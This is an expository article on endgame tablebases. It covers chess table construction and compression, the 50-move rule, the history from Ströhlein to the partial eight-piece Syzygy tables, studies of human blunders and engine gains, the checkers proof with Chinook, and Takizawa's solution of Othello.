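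The program can save more by numbering the two kings as a pair. Kings may not stand next to each other, which leaves 3,612 ways to place them, or 462 after rotations and reflections. With the king pairs numbered from 0 to 461 and the squares from 0 to 63, a simple address for king and rook against king is

address = 64 × (number of the king pair) + (number of the rook's square).

This gives 462 × 64 = 29,568 addresses for each side to move, about a ninth of the original number.

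Pawns move in only one direction, so endgames with pawns keep only the left-right symmetry, and the number of king pairs rises to 1,806. Identical pieces save space in any endgame, because swapping two white rooks leaves the position unchanged. Two identical pieces halve the size of the table, and six identical knights reduce it by a factor of 6! = 720.

Neighbouring entries often have the same value, so the tables can then be compressed. De Man's Syzygy tables split the information for each endgame into two files. One gives only the result, whichever side is to move, and engines consult it during a search. The other gives distances for only one side to move, and an engine needs it only once the game has reached that endgame. If the other side is to move, the engine can look one ply ahead. Draws need no distance, so the compressor can fill their places with whatever numbers take up the least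 space.

The seven-piece Syzygy tables cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 TB, according to revoof's Lichess announcement, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. That is about 0.35 bits per position, less than the one bit needed to store a yes-or-no answer. This much compression is possible because most entries are predictable from those around them.

### Three distances and the 50-move rule

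Under the 50-move rule, a player may claim a draw when both sides have made 50 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. Either event sets the count back to zero, so chess programmers call it a zeroing move. Tables measure the distance to a win in three main ways:

| Distance | Number of moves until |
|---|---|
| to mate (DTM) | checkmate |
| to conversion (DTC) | checkmate, or a capture or promotion that keeps the win |
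| to a zeroing move (DTZ) | checkmate, or a capture or any pawn move that keeps the win |

For king and rook against king, the three measures of distance to a win are equal, because White has no pawn to move and nothing to capture. They can differ if the defender has a piece besides the king. With queen against rook, the longest win takes 31 moves to conversion and 35 to mate.

The distance measure also affects which move a program plays. Suppose White can either take a rook and mate two moves later, or give a check that forces mate on the next move. A program using distance to conversion takes the rook, since that converts in one move, while a program using distance to mate gives the check and mates one move sooner.

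Choosing moves by distance to mate or distance to conversion can turn a win into a draw under the 50-move rule. Suppose White can either mate in 60 moves without a capture or pawn move, or mate in 80 moves with a pawn push on move 40. Distance to mate favours the 60-move line. So does distance to conversion if the pawn never promotes, because an ordinary pawn move is not a conversion. But the opponent can claim a draw after 50 moves of that line. Distance to a zeroing move favours the line with the pawn push, which resets the count with 40 moves left to play.

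Syzygy uses a version called DTZ50, which also requires the position after each zeroing move to be a win under the 50-move rule. According to Lichess, it is the only one of the usual distances that reliably avoids a 50-move draw whenever possible. But the resulting play can look unnatural, because a person often would not push a pawn as early as possible.

The rule also creates results between a win and a draw. Silver (2018), in *Endgame tablebases*, lists the five values in Syzygy tables:

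- +2: a win even if the opponent can claim 50-move draws
- +1: a win that the opponent can turn into a draw by a 50-move claim
- 0: a draw
- −1: a loss that the player can turn into a draw by a 50-move claim
- −2: a loss even with the right to claim

Players call the +1 case a cursed win and the −1 case a blessed loss.

These values assume that the count is at zero, but it may be higher during a game. If 25 moves have already passed and the next zeroing move that keeps the win is 30 moves away, the total is 55, and the opponent can claim a draw. An engine therefore has to add the current count to the distance in the table. It also has to allow for a possible error of one ply in most Syzygy distances. De Man accepted this error to save space, but kept exact distances in any table that contains a position at the limit of 100 plies.

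### From Bellman to seven pieces

People were counting endgame positions before there were computers. Stiller found a report that by about 1900 the mathematician Theodor Molien had worked out how many positions in a four-piece endgame could be won in one move, in two moves, and so on. Stiller could not find a publication of the full results.

In 1965 the American mathematician Richard Bellman proposed solving chess endgames by computer, using dynamic programming. He had developed this technique, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. The computer would store every position in an endgame and work out which ones each side could win. Bellman expected the same approach to solve checkers.

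Thomas Ströhlein carried out the first such computations in Munich between 1967 and 1969 and presented them in his doctoral thesis of 1970. Haworth (2020), in *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables*, gives the results for five endgames:

| Endgame | Longest win, in moves to conversion | Positions in the computation | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook against bare king | 16 | 65,536 | 9 minutes |
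| Queen against bare king | 10 | 65,536 | 6.5 minutes |
| Rook against bishop | 18 | 4,194,304 | 6 hours 30 minutes |
| Rook against knight | 27 | 4,194,304 | 14 hours 16 minutes |
| Queen against rook | 31 | 4,194,304 | 29 hours 9 minutes |

He used symmetry to reduce the number of positions, but ignored reflections across the diagonal to keep the program simple, which left 16 squares for one king instead of ten. The three-piece figures follow from 16 × 64 × 64 = 65,536, and a fourth piece multiplies them by 64. His computer had a quarter of a megabyte of memory, or about 2 million bits. It could not hold even one bit for each position in a four-piece endgame, so the program had to move data to and from a disk.

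Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, had a table for queen against rook by 1977, when he used it in a match against the grandmaster Walter Browne. In 1986 he published the first retrograde analysis of general five-piece endgames with up to one pawn. Lewis Stiller analyzed six-piece endgames in 1991 on a machine with 65,536 processors. His programs handled about 7.7 billion positions per endgame, close to the 462 × 64^4 that comes from counting 462 king pairs and 64 squares for each of the other four pieces, and nearly filled the machine's memory. One of the endgames had a win that took 243 moves.

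The next problem was how to distribute the tables and use them in engines. Silver recounts that Thompson's format was unsuitable for use during a search. Steven Edwards solved this and made his tables public in 1994, but the five-piece set took more than 50 GB. In 1998 Eugene Nalimov, a programmer at Microsoft, published a method that reduced the set to 7.1 GB. The six-piece set, which followed in 2005, was so large for the disks of the time that lookups slowed engines down, and it did not clearly make them stronger.

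| Tables | Year | Pieces | Distance | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nalimov | 2005 | up to 6 | to mate | 1.2 TB |
| Lomonosov | 2012 | 7, except six against one | to mate | 140 TB |
| Syzygy | 2013 | up to 6 | to a zeroing move | 150 GB |
| Syzygy | 2018 | 7 | to a zeroing move | 18.4 TB |

The Lomonosov tables are named after the Moscow State University supercomputer on which Vladimir Makhnychev and Victor Zakharov computed them. Their size is usually given as 140 TB, though revoof gives 100 TB. They were proprietary and have been offline since a ransomware attack in 2021.

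Bojun Guo produced the seven-piece Syzygy tables with de Man's generator. The work took five months on two machines, one with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory. De Man rewrote part of the generator halfway through to make better use of the hardware. The finished set was free to download. It was the first complete seven-piece set, because it included the endgames in which a lone king faces six pieces.

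### The partial eight-piece tables

Marc Bourzutschky, who had worked on seven-piece tables more than twenty years earlier, found a way to compute many of the most useful eight-piece endgames without computing all of them. His op1 tables cover positions with at least one opposing pair, which is a white pawn and a black pawn on the same column, each in the other's way. A white pawn on a2 and a black pawn on a7 form an opposing pair, for example, even though they are far apart. Neither pawn can promote until one of them captures or is captured.

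Bourzutschky computed eight-piece endgames with an opposing pair of pawns without needing any other eight-piece tables. He began with endgames that have one opposing pair and no other pawns. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position, which the existing tables cover. He then added a third pawn. If it promotes without a capture, the opposing pair remains, so the result is one of the endgames he had already computed. He continued in this way up to six pawns.

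Requiring one white pawn and one black pawn to face each other on the same column also reduces the number of positions. Pawns can stand on 48 squares, so the two pawns have 48 × 47 = 2,256 possible placements. Each column allows 15 placements with the white pawn below the black one, which makes 8 × 15 = 120 opposing pairs, about 5 per cent of the total.

The op1 tables contain about 5.0 × 10^14 legal positions, slightly more than the complete seven-piece set but only 1.3 per cent of the roughly 3.8 × 10^16 legal eight-piece positions. However, slightly more than half of the eight-piece endgames reached on Lichess in 2025 were op1 positions. Lichess attributes this to the starting position, which has eight opposing pairs, at least one of which often survives until only eight pieces are left. The tables leave out very uneven endgames in which one side has only a king and a pawn.

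The files take up 63 TiB (about 69 TB). They store distance to conversion for wins and use one special value for both draws and losses. To tell a draw from a loss, the server looks up the same position with the colours reversed. If that is a win, the original is a loss; otherwise it is a draw.

Bourzutschky, who lives in the United States, worked with Niklas Fiekas, who lives in Europe, to put the tables on Lichess. Neither had a fast enough internet connection at home, so they sent the files on three hard drives, and uploading them took another two weeks. Posts in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* suggest that the tables came online between 18 October and 10 November 2025. Lichess announced them in February 2026.

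The same idea works for nine-piece positions with at least two opposing pairs, provided every possible capture leads to an op1 position. Bourzutschky and Fiekas have computed these nine-piece tables for endgames with no pawns outside the two pairs.

### Why full eight-piece tables remain out of reach

The growth in the number of positions is the basic difficulty:

| Pieces | Separate endgames | Legal positions | Increase over one piece fewer |
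|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 2.6 × 10^10 | 207 times |
| 6 | 365 | 3.8 × 10^12 | 146 times |
| 7 | 1,001 | 4.2 × 10^14 | 112 times |
| 8 | 2,520 | 3.8 × 10^16 | 90 times |

De Man discusses the practical problems on the computer chess forum TalkChess, where he posts as syzygy. At one byte per position, the largest eight-piece tables without pawns would need 37.2 TB of memory, according to *Tablebase suggestion* (Nordlandia and syzygy, 2026). The numbering method behind this figure has 462 king pairs and 62 × 61 × 60 × 59 × 58 × 57 ways to place the other six pieces, or about 2.04 × 10^13 positions for each side to move. Storing one bit per position, and only for one side, would reduce the requirement to 2.32 TB, which is still far more memory than an ordinary computer has.

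In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (May 2026), de Man, writing as syzygy, announced a program that needs at most 128 GB of memory because it keeps most of its data on disk. It does not use the counter of untested moves. On each pass, it undoes moves from the new wins to find positions that might be losses, then checks whether every move from those positions loses. This needs only one bit per position at each stage, but the program has to read the same data many times. In a test on king and five knights against king and queen, it wrote 562 GB and read 2,110 GB to produce tables of about 36 GB.

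One of de Man's first finished tables, for king and four knights against king and two rooks, took 5 hours and 40 minutes to compute. Because the four knights are identical, as are the two rooks, this table is 4! × 2! = 48 times smaller than one with no identical pieces. De Man thought the largest tables might take 12.5 days each without pawns, and about a month each with one pawn. The statistics for his finished table agreed with those of Bourzutschky, who had computed the same endgame with a different program.

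Of the 2,520 endgames, 868 have no pawns, 792 have one and 860 have two or more. The one-pawn endgames contain about 53 per cent of all eight-piece positions. A later part of the thread *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (Koistinen and syzygy, 2026) contains a debate about how long the whole set would take. At a month each, the 792 one-pawn tables would take 66 years on a single machine, and de Man estimated that the full project would take many decades. Urban Koistinen, another programmer, had estimated about three years using 150 large hard disks, for tables that record only whether a position is a win. De Man considered Koistinen's average of five hours per computation far too optimistic.

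More machines would shorten the work, since each table without pawns can be computed independently. The one-pawn tables are harder to distribute because each depends on the tables for every piece its pawn can become. A volunteer would first have to download those tables, which may run to several terabytes.

The full set of eight-piece tables would take up 1.5 to 2 PB, roughly 100 times as much as the seven-piece Syzygy tables, and someone would have to store it and make it available. De Man sees this as the main obstacle, although Koistinen said he could afford to host 2 to 3 PB himself. De Man expects that people will eventually compute all the eight-piece tables, but is less sure about nine. Chess starts with 32 pieces, so retrograde analysis alone is very far from determining the value of the starting position.

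## What endgame tablebases revealed about human and machine play

A tablebase holds exact results, so players can look up whether a move threw away a win or a draw. An engine's estimate cannot settle this. Tablebases therefore gave chess players a way to check both their endgame books and their own play.

### Browne against Belle

Queen against rook has a reputation as a fairly easy win. *Mark Rubery Chess* attributes this to defenders who do not know how to make the win as difficult as possible. Belle, a chess machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Labs, could make it that difficult because it took its moves from Thompson's table. Grandmaster Walter Browne played two games against it with the queen, which Rubery dates to 1978 and other accounts to 1977.

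Browne failed to win the first game within the 50 moves the rules allow. According to DavidMMIX in *Browne v Belle*, play stopped after 45 moves, when Browne conceded the draw. He prepared better for the rematch and won the rook on move 50, just in time. Perfect play never needs more than 31 moves to win the rook or give mate, so even in the game he won, Browne took at least 19 more moves than necessary.

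DavidMMIX credits the win to repeated zugzwang over the last 16 moves. A player is in zugzwang when passing would be safe but every legal move makes the position worse. Browne kept reaching positions in which Belle had to weaken its defense only because it was Belle's turn.

### Verdicts that the tables overturned

Thompson's later tables contradicted endgame books on whole classes of positions. Alessandro Salvio in 1634 and Giovanni Lolli in 1763 both judged queen against two bishops to be a draw in general, and later writers largely agreed. In 1986 Thompson's analysis found wins that take up to 71 moves. Most players also considered two bishops against a knight a draw, partly because of an 1851 analysis by Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz. Two independent computer analyses in the 1980s proved it wrong.

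Computer analysis supported a forgotten human analyst's view of the ending with rook and bishop against two knights. Friedrich Amelung, who edited a chess column in Riga, studied this ending in the 1900s and considered the defence hopeless. He held a newspaper contest for the best solution to one example. After he died in 1909, other writers dismissed his claim. Max Euwe, a mathematician and former world champion, thought in 1940 that it was untrue, and in 1972 the endgame expert John Roycroft listed the ending as a known draw. Stiller found that the side with the rook and bishop wins 96 per cent of positions when it moves first, although the win can take 223 moves.

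That percentage overstates the advantage in real games, because the player to move in a randomly generated position can often capture a piece at once. Stiller nevertheless calls the ending a general win, meaning that the stronger side wins from all normal starting positions except in special cases such as an immediate fork. He concedes that the term has no precise definition.

The tables also confirmed some careful human work. In 1864 Alfred Crosskill claimed that winning with rook and bishop against rook could take more than 50 moves, and Thompson's analysis confirmed this. Lolli misjudged the ending of queen against two bishops, but he found the only position in it where White draws if it is White's turn but wins if it is Black's.

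### Record wins and the 50-move rule

The longest wins grew quickly as the tables expanded:

| Pieces | Ending | Win, in moves to conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | rook and knight against two knights | 243 |
| 7 | queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight | 517 |
| 8 | longest found without pawns | 400 |
| 8 | a win with an opposing pair of pawns | 584 |

The longest seven-piece win takes 545 moves to reach checkmate. Rocky64's *Eight-piece tablebases* describes Haworth's Law, a pattern in which each added piece roughly doubles the record. The pattern predicted about a thousand moves for eight pieces, but the longest win Marc Bourzutschky found in eight-piece endings without pawns was far shorter. Although he had generated only about 15 per cent of those endings, he was confident that he had found the longest wins because most of the other endings are too one-sided for a long fight.

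Bourzutschky suggests that a crowded board offers more captures, which shorten the play. He also thinks nine-piece endgames could behave differently. On the usual scale, a queen counts 9, a rook 5, and a bishop or knight 3, all odd numbers. The difference between the two sides must therefore be even with eight pieces, counting the kings, and odd with nine. In the 517-move win, the sides differ by one point, 12 against 11, which is impossible with eight pieces and no pawns.

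The 584-move win appeared with the partial eight-piece tables in February 2026. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) calls it "of strictly theoretical interest", because a player can force it only without the 50-move rule.

The 50-move rule goes back to Ruy López's book of 1561, and players had long known of endings that seemed to need more than 50 moves. Stiller's results showed that the conflict with the rule was much larger: in 25 of the 41 six-piece cases he tabulated, the longest win takes more than 50 moves to conversion. FIDE allowed extra moves in certain endings during the 1980s, but in 1992 it returned to 50 moves for all endings. As a result, an ending can be a general win in theory while many of its positions are only cursed wins in a tournament.

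### Mistakes in famous games

The partial eight-piece tables cover positions early enough in real games to show errors by the best players, and Lichess gives several examples. Tigran Petrosian had a win against Viktor Korchnoi in 1976 but drew. The win is hard to find even with an engine. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black's only drawing move on move 66 was a bishop retreat into the corner. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and the table confirms it immediately.

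In a 2000 game between Peter Leko and Alexander Beliavsky, White could have won even though Black's bishop moved on squares of the same colour as the corner behind his rook's pawn. As a rule of thumb, such a bishop secures a draw.

Lichess chose these games because they are instructive, so they are weak evidence of how often people make mistakes. Measuring the error rate requires a large sample of ordinary decisions.

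### What predicts a human error

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) compared human moves with endgame tablebases in every position with six or fewer pieces from about 200 million amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million tournament games between strong players. It defined a blunder as a move that worsens the game-theoretic value for the player who makes it. Turning a win into a draw is therefore a blunder, but taking 30 moves over a win that needs only 10 is not. The study excluded positions that were already lost, because no move could make their value worse. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players.

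Their main measure of difficulty is the blunder potential, β, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 15 of 20 legal moves are blunders, then β = 0.75, and a player choosing at random would go wrong three times out of four. To describe real players, Anderson and colleagues supposed that any given sound move is c times as likely to be chosen as any given blunder. The predicted blunder rate is then

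β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players, which gives these rates:

| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

Stronger players made fewer mistakes overall, but the position mattered more than the player's skill. Among amateurs rated between 1200 and 1800, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased blunders more than a drop of 600 rating points did. Tournament players rated 2700 blundered more often at a potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3.

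The effect of time pressure was similar. In games where each player had three minutes in total, the blunder rate rose sharply as the clock approached zero but was nearly flat with more than about ten seconds left. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more, even in the same position, probably because they were unsure what to do.

The researchers then trained a program to predict whether an amateur would blunder. They used 600,000 decisions, half of them blunders, so guessing would be right half the time.

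| Information given to the program | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Time left on the clock | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time | 75% |

Skill matters in chess despite the low figure for ratings. By the Elo formula, a player rated 600 points higher should score about 97 per cent. A small advantage on each move can add up to a large one over a game. Positions in the sample also varied enormously in difficulty, which left less for ratings to explain. When Anderson and colleagues held the position fixed, using 25 positions with more than 500 blunders each, ratings alone gave an accuracy of 62 per cent and time gave 54 per cent.

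In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, and the study does not explain why. Deliberate risk-taking would not account for it, because in these examples the player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so giving up the win gained nothing.

People were worse than the program at predicting these errors. In an online quiz, 720 chess players were shown pairs of positions, with the players' ratings and clocks, and asked to pick the one in which White had blundered. They were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the program. Nearly all of the program's accuracy came from the blunder potential, although the people could use everything they knew about chess. The blunder potential is calculated from the tablebase, so a player at the board has no way to work it out.

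The definition of a blunder doesn't cover the practical skill of choosing, among moves that keep the same result, the one that gives the opponent the hardest problems.

### How much tables add to an engine

Researchers can grade engines in the same way, and *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (2023) compares those two engines against tablebases. To measure how much endgame errors hurt an engine's results over whole games, which grading single positions does not show, Stockfish's developers play the engine with tablebases against the same engine without them.

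According to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, if the position on the board is in the tables, the engine discards every move that would give up the win or the draw, taking the 50-move rule into account, and searches only the rest. If the board still has too many pieces for the tables, the engine consults them whenever its search reaches a position they cover.

The benefit has shrunk over the years, though not with every release. Stockfish's *Useful data* gives the Elo gain from six-piece tables in fast games, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points in each case:

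| Stockfish version | Evaluation | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | handmade | 16.2 |
| 11 | handmade | 15.8 |
| 12 | neural network | 7.2 |
| 13 | neural network | 11.1 |
| 14 | neural network | 7.3 |
| 15 | neural network | 2.7 |
| 17.1 | neural network | 1.3 |

A gain of 16 Elo points adds about 2.3 points to the expected score over a hundred games. The gain from tablebases dropped most when the engine switched to a neural network. In the test of version 17.1, the engine with tablebases won 13,853 games, lost 13,671 and drew 22,476. Its lead of 182 wins in 50,000 games is too small to rule out chance.

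The test with version 17.1 read the tables from a fast disk, while the earlier tests kept them in memory, so slower lookups may explain part of the last drop. Uski's *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish* reports a gain of 1.77 ± 1.53 points over 38,184 games with seven-piece tables kept in 8.5 TB of memory. That gain is just outside the margin of error but still tiny.

After Uski (2025) posted the 50,000-game result on TalkChess in *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, Jörg Oster asked whether the choice of openings had hidden a benefit from the tablebases. The games began from positions that strongly favoured one side, so many might have been decided before the endgame. Another member pointed out that about 45 per cent of the games were still drawn. Oster also thought that modern engines may have become too strong for tablebases to make a measurable difference.

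These tests measure only the value of looking up positions during a game. When the same result came up in the thread started by Nordlandia and syzygy, Guy Russo argued that engines' neural networks had learned from data that included tablebase results. If so, an engine playing without tables already benefits from them indirectly.

The average gain can also be small even when there are serious errors in rare positions. Rocky64 says that the 400-move win is beyond both engine analysis and human understanding. Such positions almost never arise in games, so mistakes in them barely affect a rating.

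### Whether a table contains understanding

Around 1915 the Spanish inventor Leonardo Torres-Quevedo exhibited a machine that played king and rook against king by following rules. A person can learn such rules and explain why they work. A tablebase for the same ending allows perfect play, but it consists of tens of thousands of entries without explanations.

Donald Michie, who had given the strong solution of a game its name, wanted machines to express their knowledge in a form people could use. In 1988 he proposed a standard for machine learning under which a program must be able to improve people's performance by teaching them what it has learned, which a table alone cannot do. Michie and Ivan Bratko had already examined the wins in Thompson's five-piece tables, and people found these wins very hard to understand.

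John McCarthy expressed similar doubts in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (1989). He accepted that the tables had forced chess players to revise their endgame theory, but thought it unclear how much of their contents anyone could summarise for people to learn and use without a computer or "massive printouts".

People can learn some of what the tablebases contain. Browne learned queen against rook well enough to win within the move limit, though his play was far from perfect. Stiller also found that people can sometimes understand a mutual zugzwang, a position in which each side would prefer the other to move. In one example, Black's rook is stuck in a corner beside two white knights that protect each other, and both kings are far away. If Black must move, White's king wins the race to the corner and takes the rook. If White must move, the only piece free to move is the bishop guarding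 the rook's escape square, and the delay lets Black draw.

Noam Elkies, a mathematician who composes chess problems, built a new puzzle around another mutual zugzwang from Stiller's tables. Elkies (2001) argues that tables have contributed significantly to the art of composing endgame studies. In these cases, a person explained the position after the computer had found it. Nobody has explained the 243-move win, whose analysis Stiller calls "fairly impenetrable".

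Understanding can also mean handling new cases, which tables do badly. If a pawn is added to a six-piece position, the six-piece table has no entry for it, and someone has to compute a seven-piece table. Stockfish's neural network can evaluate any legal position, and with search it now plays almost as well without the six-piece tables as with them. By this standard the network has a stronger claim to understanding than the table, but its weights are no easier for a person to read, so it also fails Michie's test.

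## Checkers, Othello and the solving of whole games

Endgame tables add almost nothing to the results of today's chess engines, but they did far more for checkers. They helped the program Chinook overtake every human player in the 1990s, and in 2007 they supplied half of the proof that checkers is a draw. Checkers suits this method because players must capture when they can, so exchanges soon leave few enough pieces for the tables to cover.

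### Samuel's program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, developed a checkers program in the 1950s that adjusted its own evaluation function as it played. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong American player. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) dates the match to 1963 and calls the opponent only "capable". After this single win, some people believed that checkers was solved. In 1966 the program played four games each against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, the two contenders for the world championship, and lost all eight.

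### Chinook and Marion Tinsley

Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, started the Chinook project in 1989 to challenge the world checkers champion. According to IEEE Spectrum, the program combined a library of opening moves that grandmasters had played, a deep search and an endgame database. Its alpha-beta search looked 17 to 23 plies ahead in about 15 seconds on the computers of the 2000s. This depth is practical because a checkers position offers far fewer moves than a chess position.

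Schaeffer's team built the databases by retrograde analysis, starting with one piece on the board and adding one at a time. The databases record only whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw, not how many moves a win takes.

| Year | Positions covered | Number of positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | up to 4 pieces | 7.4 million |
| 1996 | up to 8 pieces | 444 billion |
| 2003 | up to 9 pieces, and 5 against 5 | 13 trillion |
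| 2005 | up to 10 pieces | 39 trillion |

*Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases*, an earlier paper by Schaeffer, Björnsson and others in the same group, dates the eight-piece set to 1993. The later date fits better with the 2007 account, in which Chinook had only part of that set for its 1994 match. The eight-piece tables took seven years to compute the first time and a month when the team repeated the work in 2001.

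Like Stockfish, Chinook used its tables whenever its search reached a position they covered. A search of about 20 plies from the middle of a game could end largely in such positions, so the tables affected Chinook's moves long before the endgame. They did not show which of several drawn positions would be hardest for a human to hold. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* notes that Schaeffer used small additional searches in positions the database listed as draws, to try to beat a fallible opponent.

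The champion was Marion Tinsley, an American mathematician who lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Chinook earned the right to challenge him in 1990 by finishing second to him in the US national championship. The American and English checkers federations did not want a computer to play for the human title, so Tinsley gave up the title in protest. The federations then created a separate world championship between humans and machines.

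| Match | Chinook's wins | Opponent's wins | Draws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992, Tinsley | 2 | 4 | 33 | Tinsley kept the title |
| 1994, Tinsley | 0 | 0 | 6 | Tinsley withdrew and Chinook took the title |
| 1994, Don Lafferty | 1 | 1 | 18 | Chinook kept the title |
| 1995, Don Lafferty | 1 | 0 | 31 | Chinook kept the title |

Tinsley withdrew from the 1994 match because he was ill, and he died of cancer eight months later, so Chinook became champion without ever winning a match against him. The 1992 result is not strong evidence that Tinsley was the better player, because if each of the six decisive games had been a coin toss, he would have won at least four of them about 34 per cent of the time. Chinook had improved by 1994, but that year's six draws are very little evidence of which was stronger.

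Schaeffer and his colleagues say that by 1996 Chinook was much stronger than every human player. They still regarded the contest with Tinsley as unfinished. A proof of the game's result offered another way to settle whether he could have beaten a machine, since a program that played perfectly would never lose if checkers was a draw.

### How the checkers proof works

A complete table for checkers would need about 5 × 10^20 entries. The team estimated that even with excellent compression it would take up 10^18 bytes, or a million terabytes. A search from the starting position without tables would have to examine about 10^21 positions, even on very optimistic assumptions. The proof combines the two methods. Tables cover every position with ten or fewer pieces, and a forward search follows each line the proof requires until it reaches a position in the tables.

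The ten-piece checkers database contains 39,271,258,813,439 positions in 237 GB, an average of 154 positions per byte, or about 0.05 bits per position. The seven-piece chess tables use 0.35 bits per position, but they also store distances. Some of the checkers results are far beyond human analysis. One win from a ten-piece position takes 279 plies, and the longest win may take more, because nobody had calculated the distances for the harder positions.

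To prove a draw, the team had to show that each side can avoid losing. Black moves first in checkers and has seven possible opening moves. Players number the 32 dark squares, so 9–13 is a move from square 9 to square 13. The proof shows that this move gives Black exactly a draw:

- If White replies 22–17, Black has to capture, and the position after the capture is a draw. White can therefore hold Black to a draw.
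- White has six other replies. For each one, the team found an answer that gives Black at least a draw, so White has no way to win.

For each of Black's other six opening moves, the team needed to find only one White reply that stops Black from forcing a win. In five cases, White's reply forces a capture, leaving a single position to solve in each. The last opening move, 12–16, also has a reply that forces a capture, but human analysts thought that line won for Black, and the team's preliminary analysis supported this. The team chose another reply, after which Black has seven possible moves, and solved all seven resulting positions. The proof therefore rests on 7 + 5 + 7 = 19 positions, each three plies into the game.

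A program called the manager decided which positions to examine next, using proof-number search, a method that Allis and two colleagues had developed for solving games. The method keeps a running estimate of the least work needed to prove each position. Suppose the program is trying to prove that Black can avoid losing, and White has three replies that require proving at least 2, 1 and 4 more positions. Black needs an answer to all of them, so the total is 7. If another Black move required only 3, the program would work on that move first. In general, it adds the numbers when the opponent is to move and takes the smallest when its own side is to move.

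The manager sent several hundred positions at a time to other computers. Chinook searched each position first, for about 15 seconds. It could sometimes prove a win or a loss, but for draws it gave only an estimate. If it proved nothing, a second program used a version of proof-number search for another 100 seconds.

At first the manager treated a sufficiently high estimate from Chinook as a win and a sufficiently low one as a loss, which gave it the outline of a proof. It then raised the threshold and repeated the process until no position counted as decided on an estimate alone. The team also gave the manager a line of best play from the human literature, to start it in a relevant part of the tree. This saved time, but the proof does not depend on it.

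The project ran from 1989, with a break between the completion of the eight-piece tables and 2001. It used more than 200 processors at its peak in 1992 and an average of 50 computers in its last year. *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* (2007) reports that the work finished in late April 2007, after eighteen and a half years.

### What the proof contains

The stored proof has only about 10^7 positions, all from the upper part of the tree. Saving every line down to the endgame database would have taken many tens of terabytes of storage, which the team did not have. When a user follows a line past the end of the stored tree, the program searches again for about two minutes to connect it to the database.

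Each stored position represents a search of roughly 10^7 others, so the forward search examined about 10^14 positions, or one in every five million in the game. The tables hold another 3.9 × 10^13, or one in 13 million. Most of the rest were irrelevant because perfect play by one side or the other avoids them.

Checkers is therefore weakly solved. If an opponent makes a losing mistake, the proof may not show how to win, although the tables give the result once ten pieces are left. The guarantee applies to the standard starting position, but tournament games start with three plies chosen at random from a list, because experts find the normal start boring. The proof did not need an exact value for most of those openings.

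A computation of this length could contain errors, so the team checked its results for consistency, and other researchers independently verified some of the tables. One known source of error was repetition, because the same position can be a draw if it has already occurred in the game and a win if it has not. A program that stores the draw and reuses it when the position has not occurred before will get the wrong answer. The team developed an improved algorithm to prevent this.

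Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that an error 40 plies from the start would almost certainly not change the final result. This is plausible, since a wrong value usually has no effect when a player has another move that is just as good. The team's checks are better evidence than this argument from probability. The team compared the main lines with published human analysis and found no mistakes in the computer's results and a few unimportant ones in the human analysis.

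The proof means that Tinsley, who occasionally made losing mistakes, could at best have drawn against the 2007 program from the usual start. It does not show who would have won in 1994, when Chinook did not yet have the solution.

### Takizawa's solution of Othello

In 2007 Schaeffer's team expected Othello to be the next popular game to be solved. Hiroki Takizawa, a researcher at the Japanese company Preferred Networks, solved it sixteen years later. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

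Endgame tables like those for checkers would not have helped much with Othello. *Pentago is a First Player Win* (Irving, 2014) distinguishes convergent games, which have fewer possible positions near the end, from divergent games, in which the number grows as players add pieces. Othello players never remove a disc, so the endgame does not narrow to a set of positions small enough to compute in advance. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) relied instead on search, using a modified version of Edax, a strong Othello program that can play the last 36 moves perfectly if it has enough time.

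Yamana (2024), in *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか*, a Japanese introduction to the result, divides the 60 moves of a full game into stages of 10, 14 and 36:

1. Takizawa listed the positions with 50 empty squares. There were 2,958,551, counting symmetrical positions once and leaving out those without a legal move. Edax spent ten seconds estimating the score of each, and longer if the score was close.
2. From these he selected 2,587 positions. If the predictions for all of them were correct, the starting position had to be a draw.
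3. For each one, a program looked 14 moves further and listed positions with 36 empty squares that would be enough to prove the prediction, again using estimates.
4. Edax solved the listed positions exactly. If a result differed from its estimate, the program corrected the estimate and drew up a new list. It stopped when no positions remained.

All 2,587 predictions were correct. Edax solved 1,505,367,525 positions with 36 empty squares and searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in the process, about 15,000 times as many as the forward search for checkers. At the speed Takizawa gives, the search would take a single 3 GHz processor core about 1,300 years. Othello has roughly 10^28 positions, so the search covered about one in 6.6 billion.

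Much of the work went into positions that looked clearly won or lost. Takizawa suspects that Edax's evaluation function makes systematic errors in positions that rarely occur in real games. A program seldom loses a game because of such errors, but a proof must cover those positions, even when they look one-sided.

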